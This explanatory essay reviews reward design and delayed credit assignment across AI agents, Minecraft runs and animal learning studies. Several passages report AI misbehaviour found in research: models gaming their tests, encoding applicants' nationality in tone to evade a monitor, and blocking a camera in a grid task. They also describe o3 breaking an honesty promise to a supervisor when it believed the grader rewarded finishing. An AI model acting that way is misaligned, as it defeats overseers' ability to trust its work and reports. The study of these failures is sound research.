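In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about AI that might learn as brains do, makes a related distinction. Some preferences concern only the state of the world long after a plan is complete, while others also concern what happens along the way. An agent could satisfy the preference "people will end up in control" by taking control and handing it back much later, which the preference "people will remain in control" rules out. Byrnes expects powerful future systems to have at least some preferences about the distant future, and thinks they will also need preferences about what happens along the way.

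One objection is that a long horizon makes planning worthwhile but does not ensure that the agent learns to plan. The item-collecting agent in Minecraft had a reason to eat but never learned to. The agents in the maze did collect useful keys, but they kept collecting keys after these had stopped being useful, which looks more like a habit than a plan.

Agents can also learn foresight from immediate feedback. Language models learn by predicting one piece of text at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. People can reward an action immediately because they expect it to be useful later, as a parent might praise a child for packing a coat.

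The claim also tends to conflate when a reward arrives with what it depends on. A reward at the end of a game can depend on how the player won, for instance if the designer subtracts points for every villager harmed. Likewise, an immediate reward can depend on someone's judgement about the distant future. Byrnes's distinction concerns the content of a preference, and moving the reward earlier or later does not determine that content.

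### Rewarding approval instead of results

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a training method on this separation of timing and content. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The agent learns only from the reward for its current action:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\big]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward from the task. The approval, $r^A$, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer has to judge the action before seeing its results. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to work.

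MONA is meant to prevent multi-step specification gaming, in which an early action sets up a later one and neither would earn the reward alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later situation and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the current ones. They tested MONA against ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both.

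In the first experiment, a small version of Google's Gemini 1.5 wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for tests that were correct, even if they were too easy. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better. The pattern is clear over ten training runs of each kind, although the researchers had first prompted the model to program badly so that there was room for improvement.

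In the second environment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only its summary. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than was possible without using nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, it made a Welsh applicant's finances sound healthy but added warnings to identical figures for an English applicant. The MONA model scored about the maximum possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

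In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, a model hid information about nationality in its tone, probably not because of the penalty they used in training. They present the hiding as the model learning to evade a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. In one experiment, however, they reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so that it rewarded mentions, and the model still hid the information. They think it was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

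The third environment is the most relevant to the dispute about delay. An agent in a small grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the run when it detects a box going in. The agent can use a box to block the camera and then push both boxes into the hole for 2 points. The second point offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps.

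The researchers varied the agent's horizon, the number of steps ahead it optimised. With approval based on the intended behaviour, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed in a single box and stopped. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, it performed well at some horizons without tampering.

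This is good evidence that a longer horizon can be enough to make tampering worthwhile, since nothing else changed. It is weaker evidence about what agents learn by trial and error, because in the main experiment the researchers calculated the best policy directly. The agent also had only one way to prepare, so the result doesn't show a general tendency to seek resources.

By design, an agent trained with MONA usually earns less of the measured reward than one with ordinary training, and it will not learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. In early 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

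The method also doesn't prevent an agent from gaming its reward within a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. The protection also disappears if approval depends on results. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on how well a frozen copy of the model did with each summary, and the agent soon learned to signal an applicant's nationality to the copy through the tone of its summaries.

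Richard Ngo has raised a more basic objection, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Short-sighted training removes an incentive to game the reward over several steps, but a model may still act on long-term aims it acquired in some other way.

In an open-world game, approval could solve some of the problems that delay causes. A person who knows Minecraft would approve of carrying the crafting table underground, so an agent could learn to do this before it had ever made a stone pickaxe. But like other rewards based on human judgement, approval would take a lot of people's time to provide throughout training.

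### Do agents seek reward itself?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a reinforcement learning agent does not necessarily want reward, even though training selects for behaviour that earns it. In Turner's account, a reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and that computation need not involve any idea of reward. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes Turner's example of a robot that learns to grab trash whenever its vision system detects some in front of it. If this robot later found a button that delivers reward, it would have no particular reason to press it, because its training reinforced grabbing trash.

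The argument fits most game-playing agents well. PPO uses the reward to adjust the network, but the policy usually receives only a picture of the game. A trained CoinRun agent plays the same way if nobody calculates a reward.

Byrnes partly agrees. In the kind of agent Byrnes has in mind, the value function evaluates possible plans and the reward only corrects the value function afterwards, so the two can differ. For example, many people avoid an addictive drug that they know would feel good, and some addicts take medicine that blocks the pleasure.

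However, each correction brings the value function closer to the actual reward, including its mistakes. If a designer penalises lying whenever someone detects it, the agent gets the same feedback as if the penalty were for being caught. Byrnes expects the agent to end up avoiding detection, and thinks enough training of this kind leads to agents that exploit their reward or seize control of it. Stopping the corrections early would limit this, but the agent's goals would then depend on the order in which it happened to learn things.

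Much of the disagreement is about whether the agent can represent its reward and has had enough experience to learn that doing so is useful. A CoinRun agent has no concept of a designer, whereas language models are trained on text about reinforcement learning and often represent the fact that an automatic grader will score their work.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether such models act on what they believe the grader rewards. This is hard to see in ordinary behaviour, because trying to please the grader and trying to do the task lead to the same actions as long as the grader rewards the task. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the models' beliefs by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any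 cost while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The difference in behaviour between the copies measures how strongly the model follows the grader. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model promised a supervisor to be honest and could then finish the work only by breaking that promise.

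| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts. The documents made the late version honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. They did not teach it to lie, because it already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents.

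On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the late versions also sided with the grader more than the early versions did. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, the models' preferences changed much less during training. This makes it less likely that the late versions had simply become better at absorbing documents. However, the size of the effect varied between tasks, and all the versions come from a single training run.

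Training a model to game its tests also made it follow the grader's preferences more. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This may be because Olmo had less reinforcement learning, or was trained on less varied tasks, than o3.

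According to the leading theory, models learn to work out what the grader rewards because they train on many kinds of task. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 kinds, each with its own useful trick. Training reinforces any one trick in only a thousandth of the attempts. Working out what the grader rewards, and then doing it, can succeed on every task, so training reinforces this approach far more often. In a single game with a fixed reward, an agent can succeed with habits specific to that game.

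*Physics of RL* turns this idea into a simple mathematical model. In this model, reasoning about reward can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, and reports tests on real models. The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to find out which pressures make unwanted traits more common, so that developers can address the cause.

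These theories are compatible with both Turner's and Byrnes's views. As Turner argued, reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, and in a model that has learned about graders, that computation can be about the grader.

Alexander Meinke, who worked on both Apollo papers, distinguishes reward-seeking from specification gaming. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), he points out that the CoastRunners boat gamed its reward without any concept of reward. A language model, by contrast, may refrain from cheating only because it expects a grader to notice. Meinke considers today's models fairly consistently reward-seeking, which goes further than these experiments, where the effect appeared in o3 and gpt-oss-120b but not in Olmo. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is more cautious. Its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current systems as still somewhat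 incoherent, though it increasingly resembles a drive to score well.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that seeking reward is only one of the motivations that would do well in training. Several goals also fit the rewards in CoinRun, where moving the coin in a few levels helped because an agent that ran to the right then lost reward. But a model that correctly works out what each grader rewards loses nothing when the designer adds new tasks, so Højmark and colleagues doubt that more varied training will remove this tendency.

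## Agents given a goal in words or pictures

An instruction such as "defeat the Ender Dragon" defines success but gives the agent no reward to guide it toward that goal. The instruction alone can be enough for an agent that already knows how the game works.

A language model can list the steps to Minecraft's dragon before it acts in the game, so it does not have to find the dragon by luck. A player who has read about the game can work out such a list by reasoning backwards from the dragon. The dragon lives in a separate realm called the End, which the player enters through a portal in an underground stronghold. Opening the portal takes Eyes of Ender, which are made from ender pearls and blaze powder. The powder comes from blazes, which live in the Nether, another realm that the player enters through an obsidian portal. The list continues back to cutting down the first tree. VPT's reward function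 gave points for a similar list, which was worked out by hand.

### Four agents and one instruction

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes a run in which four AI agents killed the dragon in 27 hours and 14 minutes. The agents were copies of one general-purpose coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model. They started with nothing in a randomly generated world, on Easy difficulty, with cheat commands disabled and no human input.

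The agents received one paragraph of instructions about the game. It made defeating the dragon the only criterion, allowed any means within the rules of survival mode, and left the agents to divide the work among themselves. They also had general instructions to check their results, build reusable tools, record lessons and report honestly. Nobody gave them a strategy or awarded points along the way.

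Each agent controlled one player through Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots. The agent wrote a short JavaScript program, for instance to walk somewhere and mine all the iron ore nearby, and then read a text report of the player's position, health, belongings and any errors. Mineflayer provides basic actions such as digging, crafting and attacking, and a plugin plans walking routes. The agents could also use the game's chat, a shared memory for notes, and ordinary software tools, including web search, but their programs and chat contain no sign that they looked anything up online.

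Writing programs makes the task much shorter in terms of decisions. The run lasted almost 2 million game updates, and a discount factor of 0.999 per update would shrink the reward for the dragon to about 10⁻⁸⁵². But the team wrote only 2,783 programs, or about 700 per player, and the same discount factor per program would leave half the reward. (This is only an illustration, since the agents received no reward during the run.)

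### From stone tools to the dragon

Faldor and colleagues divide the run into thirteen steps, timed from the first program to the moment any player completed the step.

| Step | Time | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Stone tools | 0 h 06 min | Mining iron |
| Iron tools | 0 h 14 min | Mining harder materials |
| Bucket | 0 h 14 min | Carrying lava and water to make obsidian |
| Flint and steel | 1 h 04 min | Lighting the Nether portal |
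| Nether portal | 1 h 42 min | Entering the Nether |
| Nether fortress | 2 h 57 min | Finding blazes |
| Ender pearls | 3 h 06 min | Making Eyes of Ender |
| Blaze rods | 4 h 17 min | Making blaze powder for the eyes |
| Eyes of Ender | 10 h 43 min | Finding the stronghold and opening its portal |
| Stronghold | 13 h 17 min | Reaching the portal to the End |
| The End | 13 h 33 min | Reaching the dragon |
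| All ten crystals destroyed | 26 h 34 min | Stopping the dragon from healing |
| Dragon defeated | 27 h 14 min | The goal |

The team got diamonds within two hours. DreamerV3, which learned from milestone rewards, needed about nine days of continuous play to get its first diamond, according to Scientific American. The two systems had very different controls, but most of the gap probably comes from the knowledge each started with.

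The agents, named janesick, auratian, gyldenia and bulicame, agreed on roles in the first 15 minutes. One gathered food and supplies, one made iron tools, one looked for diamonds and one prepared the portal. They also used what they knew about monsters. An Enderman teleports towards a player who looks at it, but it is almost three blocks tall. Three of the agents therefore built shelters with ceilings two blocks high, too low for an Enderman to enter, and collected pearls from inside.

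To find the stronghold, janesick threw two Eyes of Ender from different places. A thrown eye flies towards the nearest stronghold, so janesick recorded both flights and calculated where the lines crossed. The crossing point was 43 metres from the portal room.

The early steps went quickly, but the team then spent over six hours bringing blaze powder back from the Nether. The agents knew what they needed but kept losing it. janesick burned to death while carrying twelve portions, and a fireball from a Ghast, a flying monster, destroyed a pile of dropped items. Later, auratian drowned with all twelve Eyes of Ender. Two teammates told bulicame exactly where the eyes were and when they would vanish, and bulicame recovered them with two and a half minutes to spare.

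### Learning from notes

The agents improved during the run by writing notes and reusable code. Nineteen minutes in, gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting and explained how to avoid it. All four agents used a function with this fix, in 655 programs altogether. After the Ghast's fireball, auratian posted a rule for the team, and two minutes later janesick posted the cause and a solution. By writing down what caused a failure, the agents did credit assignment in words. An agent that identifies the cause can change its behaviour after one mistake, whereas an algorithm such as PPO needs many runs to separate the cause from everything else that happened.

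Agents can still take a long time to identify why they are failing. The dragon killed the agents 69 times. Between attempts they wrote rules, such as never waiting on the arrival platform and approaching the dragon only when it perches. About 21 hours into the run, more than seven hours after the team entered the End, auratian pointed out that crystals on ten pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. Minecraft guides explain this, so the model had very probably learned it in training, but the team had not acted on it. The agents then climbed beside the pillars on stacks of dirt and punched the crystals. They destroyed the last one after another four hours and forty minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes later. The agent that struck the final blow, bulicame, had 2.5 of its 20 health points left.

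The players died 605 times. They lost time and belongings when they died, but no points, and they sometimes died on purpose. When the dragon got stuck, all four jumped into the void, because they would wake up in their beds and the End would reset once it was empty. An agent with a large penalty for dying, like the one the Algoverse team trained to survive, would have had a reason to avoid this trick.

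Without rewards, the agents had to judge their own progress, and they sometimes got it wrong. One of auratian's programs reported a success that had not happened, which auratian corrected two minutes later. One second after burning to death, janesick reported returning with blaze powder, and gyldenia noticed the contradiction. The game server recorded the final victory, so that result does not depend on the agents' own reports. A fifth agent, which watched but did not play, found no specification gaming, and neither did the researchers in a sample of the logs.

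### How far the result goes

Mineflayer gave the agents information that people do not have, including which blocks lie behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder. On Easy difficulty, monsters do less damage and hunger cannot kill a player. The researchers also stress that the model already had a lot of knowledge about Minecraft and Mineflayer, so the run does not test whether it could play an unfamiliar game.

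During the run, 22% of the programs ended in an error, and the game server restarted six times. This was the researchers' first and only run, so there is no success rate. They estimate that using the model up to the win would cost about $520 at the introductory list price, or $1,040 at the standard price.

People reportedly take a median of 45 hours to complete the game's main story. This comparison makes the agents look slightly better than they should, because four players at about 27 hours each add up to 109 hours of play. The fastest human run in a random world took less than seven minutes.

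Two hobby projects had already reported killing the dragon. One used a single Claude Opus 5 agent on Normal difficulty, with 37 high-level Minecraft tools. The other used a fixed world, chosen for speed, on Peaceful difficulty. Faldor and colleagues therefore claim only that their agents were the first to do it using just the standard library, without a world scouted in advance or extra game tools written by people. Such tools can contain much of the knowledge that an agent would otherwise have to learn from rewards.

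### An explosion and several hours of potatoes

A month earlier, the independent evaluator Vals AI had streamed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra playing Minecraft by itself. In a post of 15 September, which PCGURU's *Ráeresztették a GPT-6 Astrát a Minecraftra* (2026) reproduces, Vals AI said the model had got further than any previous AI system. Astra had built a semi-automatic blaze farm, collected six blaze rods, killed at least six Endermen and obtained three pearls. Faldor and colleagues date the Claude agent's victory over the dragon to the same day, so Astra's record was short-lived, if it stood at all.

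According to IT之家's *Vals AI评测GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Chinese news report, Astra put its rare items in a wooden chest at its camp, next to the bed where it would reappear after dying. A creeper, a green monster that explodes, destroyed the chest and the bed, and Astra lost nearly all the items. For the next several hours, it only grew potatoes, although viewers urged it to continue. It wrote itself reminders to carry important items and never leave them in an unprotected chest. It also mistook sugar cane for a creeper, then noted that the tall green things ahead were sugar cane.

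IT之家 and Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* put the stream's length at 141 hours, while PCGURU gives 21. The longer figure is more plausible because IT之家 also reports that the lost items had taken over a hundred hours to collect.

Astra's actions have simpler possible explanations than the depression or trauma the press described. Astra may have farmed potatoes because a player who has lost everything needs food before setting out again. The reminders may also have kept Astra at home. A language model bases its next action on the text it is given, and Astra's text now contained warnings about creepers and a long record of farming. Neither explanation accounts very well for several hours of farming, and nobody has tested them. Researchers could do so by restoring the game to just after the explosion and letting the model continue several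 times, with and without its notes.

IT之家 also mentions that the behaviour may have deteriorated after negative feedback to the model's objective. This would be surprising, because language models do not normally train while they play. The explosion could change what Astra read and wrote, but it would not adjust the network as a negative reward could during training.

Astra's lesson was also only partly right. The Gemini agents lost blaze powder and Eyes of Ender because the players carrying them died. The team got the eyes back because a teammate was nearby, but Astra was playing alone.

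### The rewards behind these models

Neither model had to learn from rewards for blaze rods or dragons during these games, but rewards had already helped shape at least one of them. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement that the model builds on the company's work in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Faldor and colleagues do not describe how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 4 Argon, but developers now commonly use reinforcement learning to make models better at programming, so Google DeepMind very likely did too.

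The two kinds of training plausibly contributed different things. The recipe for an Eye of Ender appears in many guides, so a model can learn it by predicting text. Writing a program, reading the error and trying again is closer to what developers reward in software tasks. If so, rewards from outside the game helped the agents carry out a plan whose steps came mostly from text. Running a model in the same Minecraft world before and after its reinforcement learning would test this guess, but neither project did so.

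The runs are therefore good evidence that an agent can reach a distant goal without any reward for it in that game, but not that developers could have built such agents without rewards. They also fit the conjecture by Sorg and colleagues that better learners need less guidance from the reward, since the Gemini agents succeeded with only a statement of the goal.

### Turning a recording into goals

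An agent can also learn to pursue goals from recordings without stated goals. *Hindsight relabelling* does this by treating what happened later in a recording as the goal of the earlier actions.

Suppose a recording shows a player who sets out to find a cave, gets lost and comes across a village. The player never finds the cave, but if the goal is changed to a picture of the village, the recording becomes a successful example of how to get there. Every recording therefore contains successes, so an agent can learn from it without waiting for a first reward. Ten minutes of video at 20 frames a second has 12,000 frames, which form about 72 million pairs of an earlier frame and a later one that could serve as the goal.

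The value function now depends on the goal $g$ as well as the situation $s$:

$$V(s, g) \approx P(\text{the player later reaches } g \mid \text{the player is in } s)$$

Copying the players who reached a goal can teach an agent a method that usually fails. Suppose players can look for a village by following a river, which works 10% of the time, or by climbing a hill to look around, which works 90% of the time. If 95% of players follow the river, they account for 68% of the recordings that end at a village. An agent that copied successful players would therefore usually follow the river, while an agent with an accurate value function would climb the hill because it compares how often each choice works.

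### Pan-1

*A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (July 2026), from the robotics company Pantograph, applies relabelling to internet video. The largest model, Pan, has 4 billion parameters, and the user gives it a goal as a picture.

Like the videos behind VPT, these videos contain neither rewards nor a record of the player's actions. Relabelling makes up for the missing rewards. Because the actions are missing, Pantograph's model first learns only a value function and a prediction of the next frame for a player pursuing a given goal, both of which can be learned from pictures alone. It then learns to play from a smaller set of recordings that include actions. Pantograph argues that a good value function makes this last stage much easier, because the agent only has to choose the next action that raises the value, without working through the whole chain of later actions.

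The chance of reaching a goal also depends on who is playing. An expert standing in front of a half-built wall is more likely to finish it than a beginner. Pantograph therefore suggests that the value function should infer the player's habits and skill from the video itself.

Alex, one of Pantograph's founders, said in an online discussion of the model that it trained on about 500,000 hours of Minecraft video, roughly seven times as much as VPT. Nobody had to pick out good goal pictures, because although many pairs of frames teach the model little (a goal a twentieth of a second away is trivial), enough are hard for it to learn from. The team designed its tests after training, and the model could attempt them without further practice, whereas Dreamer needs a hand-written reward for each new task.

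Pantograph reports that Pan can fight monsters, find particular objects, get through obstacle courses and build structures to match a picture. Pan's goals include extending a stone wall, adding a wooden floor to a house and getting out of the snow. These tasks are much shorter than killing the dragon. Alex also described the model as a lot less consistent than the conventional programs that control game characters, though capable of more varied behaviour.

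### What a picture leaves out

With relabelling, the designer does not have to write a reward, but the agent's success still depends on whether its view matches the goal picture. As with other proxy rewards, the agent can match the picture without doing the task. An agent told to extend a wall might instead stand where an existing wall fills the screen as it does in the picture.

An agent may not be able to tell a wall from the view of a wall using the training videos, because the two appear together when people build one, much as the coin and the end of the level did in CoinRun. The agent could learn to produce either the wall or the view.

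Pictures from Minecraft can also be ambiguous to an agent that is trying to do the right thing. *Open World Multi Task Control Through Goal Aware Representation Learning* (2023) finds that scenes from different tasks are much harder to tell apart in Minecraft than in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks. A picture of a player facing a cow might mean that the agent should find a cow, milk it or kill it. The paper also notes that much of the player's surroundings is hidden from view. For example, a picture of a closed chest does not show whether the chest should contain diamonds.

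A written goal can state such things directly, and Alex says Pantograph plans to add language to its larger models. But a written goal can also omit something important. The combat prompt for NetHack, for example, didn't exclude the player's pet.

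## How animals learn from delayed rewards

Researchers can't explain a goal to a laboratory rat, so it has to learn from the food, drink or illness that follows its actions. When these consequences are delayed, the rat faces the same problem as a game-playing agent, but has to solve it without millions of practice runs.

### What a few seconds of delay do

Cardinal and Cheung (2005), in *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*, put hungry rats in a cage with two levers. Each press of one lever produced a food pellet, either immediately or after 10 or 20 seconds, and the other lever did nothing. Among rats without brain damage, eight for each delay, those that had to wait learned more slowly and were still pressing less often after 14 sessions. Every group learned to press the working lever more than the other.

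When food is delayed, rats press the lever less often, possibly because they fail to notice that the lever produces food, or because they know this but value late food less.

The researchers also damaged the core of the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain that receives reward signals from dopamine neurons, in other rats. When food came immediately, these rats pressed slightly more than healthy ones, but when it was delayed by 10 or 20 seconds, they pressed much less. Damage after training reduced pressing only when food was delayed, so the region seems to help rats both learn to work for delayed food and keep working for it.

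Damage to the hippocampus, a region that helps animals remember places, had nearly the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice*, Cheung and Cardinal (2005) repeated the lever experiment with rats that had lost most of this region. When food came immediately, these rats pressed less than healthy ones. With a 10-second delay the two groups were about equal, and with a 20-second delay the damaged rats pressed more. The difference at 20 seconds could be due to chance, since the healthy group had only five rats, but the overall pattern is statistically significant. The damaged rats also had a slightly shorter wait between their last press and the food, which may have made the task a little easier.

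Cheung and Cardinal's explanation is that when food arrives 20 seconds after a press, the rat may link it to the cage instead of the lever, because it is still in the cage but no longer pressing. A rat that is bad at remembering places would make this mistake less often. Earlier experiments support this explanation. Rats learned better from delayed food if they had first spent time in the cage with nothing happening, but this helped less if they had received free food there.

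The same damage made rats less likely to choose a larger, delayed food reward. In another test, rats could have one pellet immediately or four pellets after a delay of up to 60 seconds. A new choice came every 100 seconds whichever lever they pressed, so taking the single pellet never saved time. Rats with hippocampal damage preferred four pellets when there was no delay, but tended to take the single pellet when the larger reward came late. Learning from a delayed reward and being willing to wait for one therefore seem to be separate abilities. An agent also has separate settings for them, with lambda controlling how credit spreads and the discount factor controlling how much distant rewards are valued.

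Rats can also learn with longer delays than these. In other experiments, they learned to break a light beam for food that came about 30 seconds later. They learned this without any signal, but more easily when a tone sounded as soon as they broke the beam.

### Illness hours after a meal

Animals can learn to avoid a food that makes them ill several hours after they eat it. In *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association*, rats drank an unfamiliar saccharin solution and later received an injection that made them ill. They learned to avoid the taste when the injection came up to 8 hours later, but not when it came 20 hours later.

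Part of the explanation is that few things could have caused the illness. In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* (Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues, 2025), mice drank grape Kool-Aid and received a similar injection 30 minutes later. After this single experience, mice that had never tasted the drink strongly avoided it, but mice that had drunk it on four earlier days without harm still preferred it to water. An animal that blames only new flavours has far fewer possible causes to consider than a rat that might blame the lever, the cage or anything it did in the past 20 seconds.

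Zimmerman and colleagues also recorded neurons in the central amygdala, which receives signals about taste and illness. The new flavour activated 34% of the neurons, compared with 11% for water. Nearly all of them became less active when the mice stopped drinking. Half an hour later, the illness reactivated mainly the neurons that had responded to the new flavour. The neurons that the illness signal activated most strongly also responded more to the flavour two days later.

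This suggests that the brain does not keep the flavour neurons firing until illness arrives. Something must still mark which neurons to reactivate, perhaps a chemical change that the recordings could not detect. The researchers created the aversion by stimulating the brainstem neurons that signal illness, and destroying those neurons weakened learning. They did not block the reactivation alone, so they have not shown that it causes the learning.

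Gallistel (2025), in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, argues that taste aversion is not really an exception, because what matters is how long a delay is relative to the usual time between such events. Gallistel calls this ratio *informativeness*:

$$\text{informativeness} = \frac{\text{average time between outcomes}}{\text{time from signal to outcome}}$$

If an animal falls ill about once every 1,000 hours, a flavour tasted 4 hours before the illness has an informativeness of 250. A lever press 20 seconds before a pellet has an informativeness of only 3 if a pellet arrives every minute. Gallistel also describes rats that learned to press a lever from a single reward, with delays of 2 and 16 minutes.

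The idea explains why animals might learn with delays of hours in one setting and struggle with delays of seconds in another. It explains less well why the rats learned with a delay of 8 hours but not 20, since the longer delay reduces the ratio by only a factor of 2.5. It also does not explain by itself why an animal does not associate a familiar flavour with illness, unless the calculation includes the earlier occasions when the animal drank it and stayed well.

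### Bridging the delay with a signal

A *conditioned reinforcer* is a signal, such as a click, that comes to act as a reward because it predicts one. A trainer can give the signal at the moment an animal does the right thing, even if the food comes later.

*A Novel Task for the Investigation of Action Acquisition* (Stafford, Thirkettle and colleagues, 2012) used a light in this way to train rats to move a joystick, which hung from the ceiling of the cage, into an unmarked target area. The rats first learned that the light came before food. The researchers then rewarded any movement of the joystick, and finally only movements that reached the target. The light came on as soon as the joystick got there, marking which part of a long, wandering movement had worked. The six rats improved within each session, although their performance varied a lot. The study had no comparison group without the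 light, so the light-beam experiment, which used a tone, is better evidence that an immediate signal helps.

A value function helps an agent in much the same way:

| Rat with a light | Agent making a pickaxe |
|---|---|
| Food follows the light, so the light comes to predict food | A reward follows standing beside a table with wood, so that situation gains value |
| A movement turns on the light | Placing a table puts the agent in that situation |
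| The light is better than the rat expected, which reinforces the movement before any food arrives | The prediction error is positive, which reinforces placing the table before any reward arrives |
| An earlier signal that predicts the light can gain value too | An earlier situation, such as carrying wood, can gain value too |

Animal trainers choose their signal and can time it exactly, while an agent's value function assigns a value to every situation, whether or not it is a useful guide. A conditioned reinforcer, such as a light that signals food, also gradually loses its power to reinforce if food stops following it, whereas a milestone reward keeps its full value even if it never leads to the goal.

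### Dopamine as a prediction error

Many neuroscientists think the brain calculates something like the prediction error and broadcasts it with dopamine, a chemical some neurons release to influence others. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* (Alikaya, Rack-Wildner and Stauffer, 2017) reviews the evidence from monkeys. A macaque has fewer than 200,000 dopamine neurons, but they reach large parts of the brain. They normally fire up to about eight times a second and can briefly reach 20 to 30.

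When a monkey receives unexpected juice, its dopamine neurons fire a burst. Once the monkey has learned that a picture or sound predicts the juice, they fire at the signal and hardly respond to the juice. If another signal reliably comes before that one, the burst moves to the earlier signal. When the monkey gets less juice than it expected, the neurons fire less than usual. The prediction error behaves the same way in an agent whose value function passes credit back to earlier events.

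Other results test the idea more closely. If a signal already predicts the juice and researchers add a second signal beside it, the juice is no surprise, and the neurons do not learn to respond to the second signal. The neurons fire in a burst when juice arrives earlier than expected. They respond less to signals that predict juice after a longer delay, as expected if the brain discounts later rewards.

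These are all correlations, but Stauffer and other researchers also changed the dopamine signal directly. They showed a monkey two pictures that predicted the same amount of juice and used light to activate its dopamine neurons after one of them. The monkey began choosing that picture more often. When they shone the light into the other side of the brain, where the neurons did not respond to light, the monkey chose the two pictures equally often. The experiment involved only one monkey, but it is good evidence that dopamine can teach an animal to value something.

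The account does not fully explain why some dopamine neurons respond to new or unpleasant events, although these responses depend partly on how easily the animal can tell good signals from bad ones. When both signals were pictures, about 40% of the neurons responded to the one that predicted an unpleasant outcome. Far fewer did so when one signal was a picture and the other a sound.

The dopamine response to a signal also depends on what the animal plans to do. In *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* (Bernklau, Righetti and colleagues, 2024), a sound told mice whether to lick a left or a right spout for water. As the mice got better at the task, their dopamine response to the water shrank, but their response to the sound did not grow to match. After the rule changed, many mice licked mostly on one side, and the sound then caused more dopamine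 release on trials they went on to get right. This makes sense because a mouse that always licks left can expect water only when left is correct. An agent's value function also estimates the return under its current policy, so this part of the result fits the prediction-error account quite well.

Researchers also disagree about how credit for a reward reaches the earlier signal. *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making* presents evidence that people can learn a long sequence from a single success, which one-step methods cannot do. *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens* reports that its animals learned only within a limited time window, whereas a one-step method can link events across any interval given enough repetitions. Eligibility traces can explain both findings, but a trace that fades within seconds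 cannot explain taste aversion.

### When more rewards teach no more

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, San Francisco, posed a larger challenge in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water about a second after a short tone. The mice did not have to do anything to get it, but once they had learned what the tone meant, they began licking before the sugar water arrived. The gap between one reward and the next tone differed between groups.

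| Gap | Rewards before the mice learned | Gap × rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

Up to a gap of 10 minutes, the mice needed about an hour and a half of training, however many rewards they received. Mice with 10-minute gaps had a tenth as many rewards as mice with one-minute gaps and learned just as soon. If the amount learned from each reward is proportional to the gap $T$, a training period of length $H$ contains $H/T$ rewards, each worth $kT$ for some constant $k$. The total is

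$$\frac{H}{T} \times kT = kH$$

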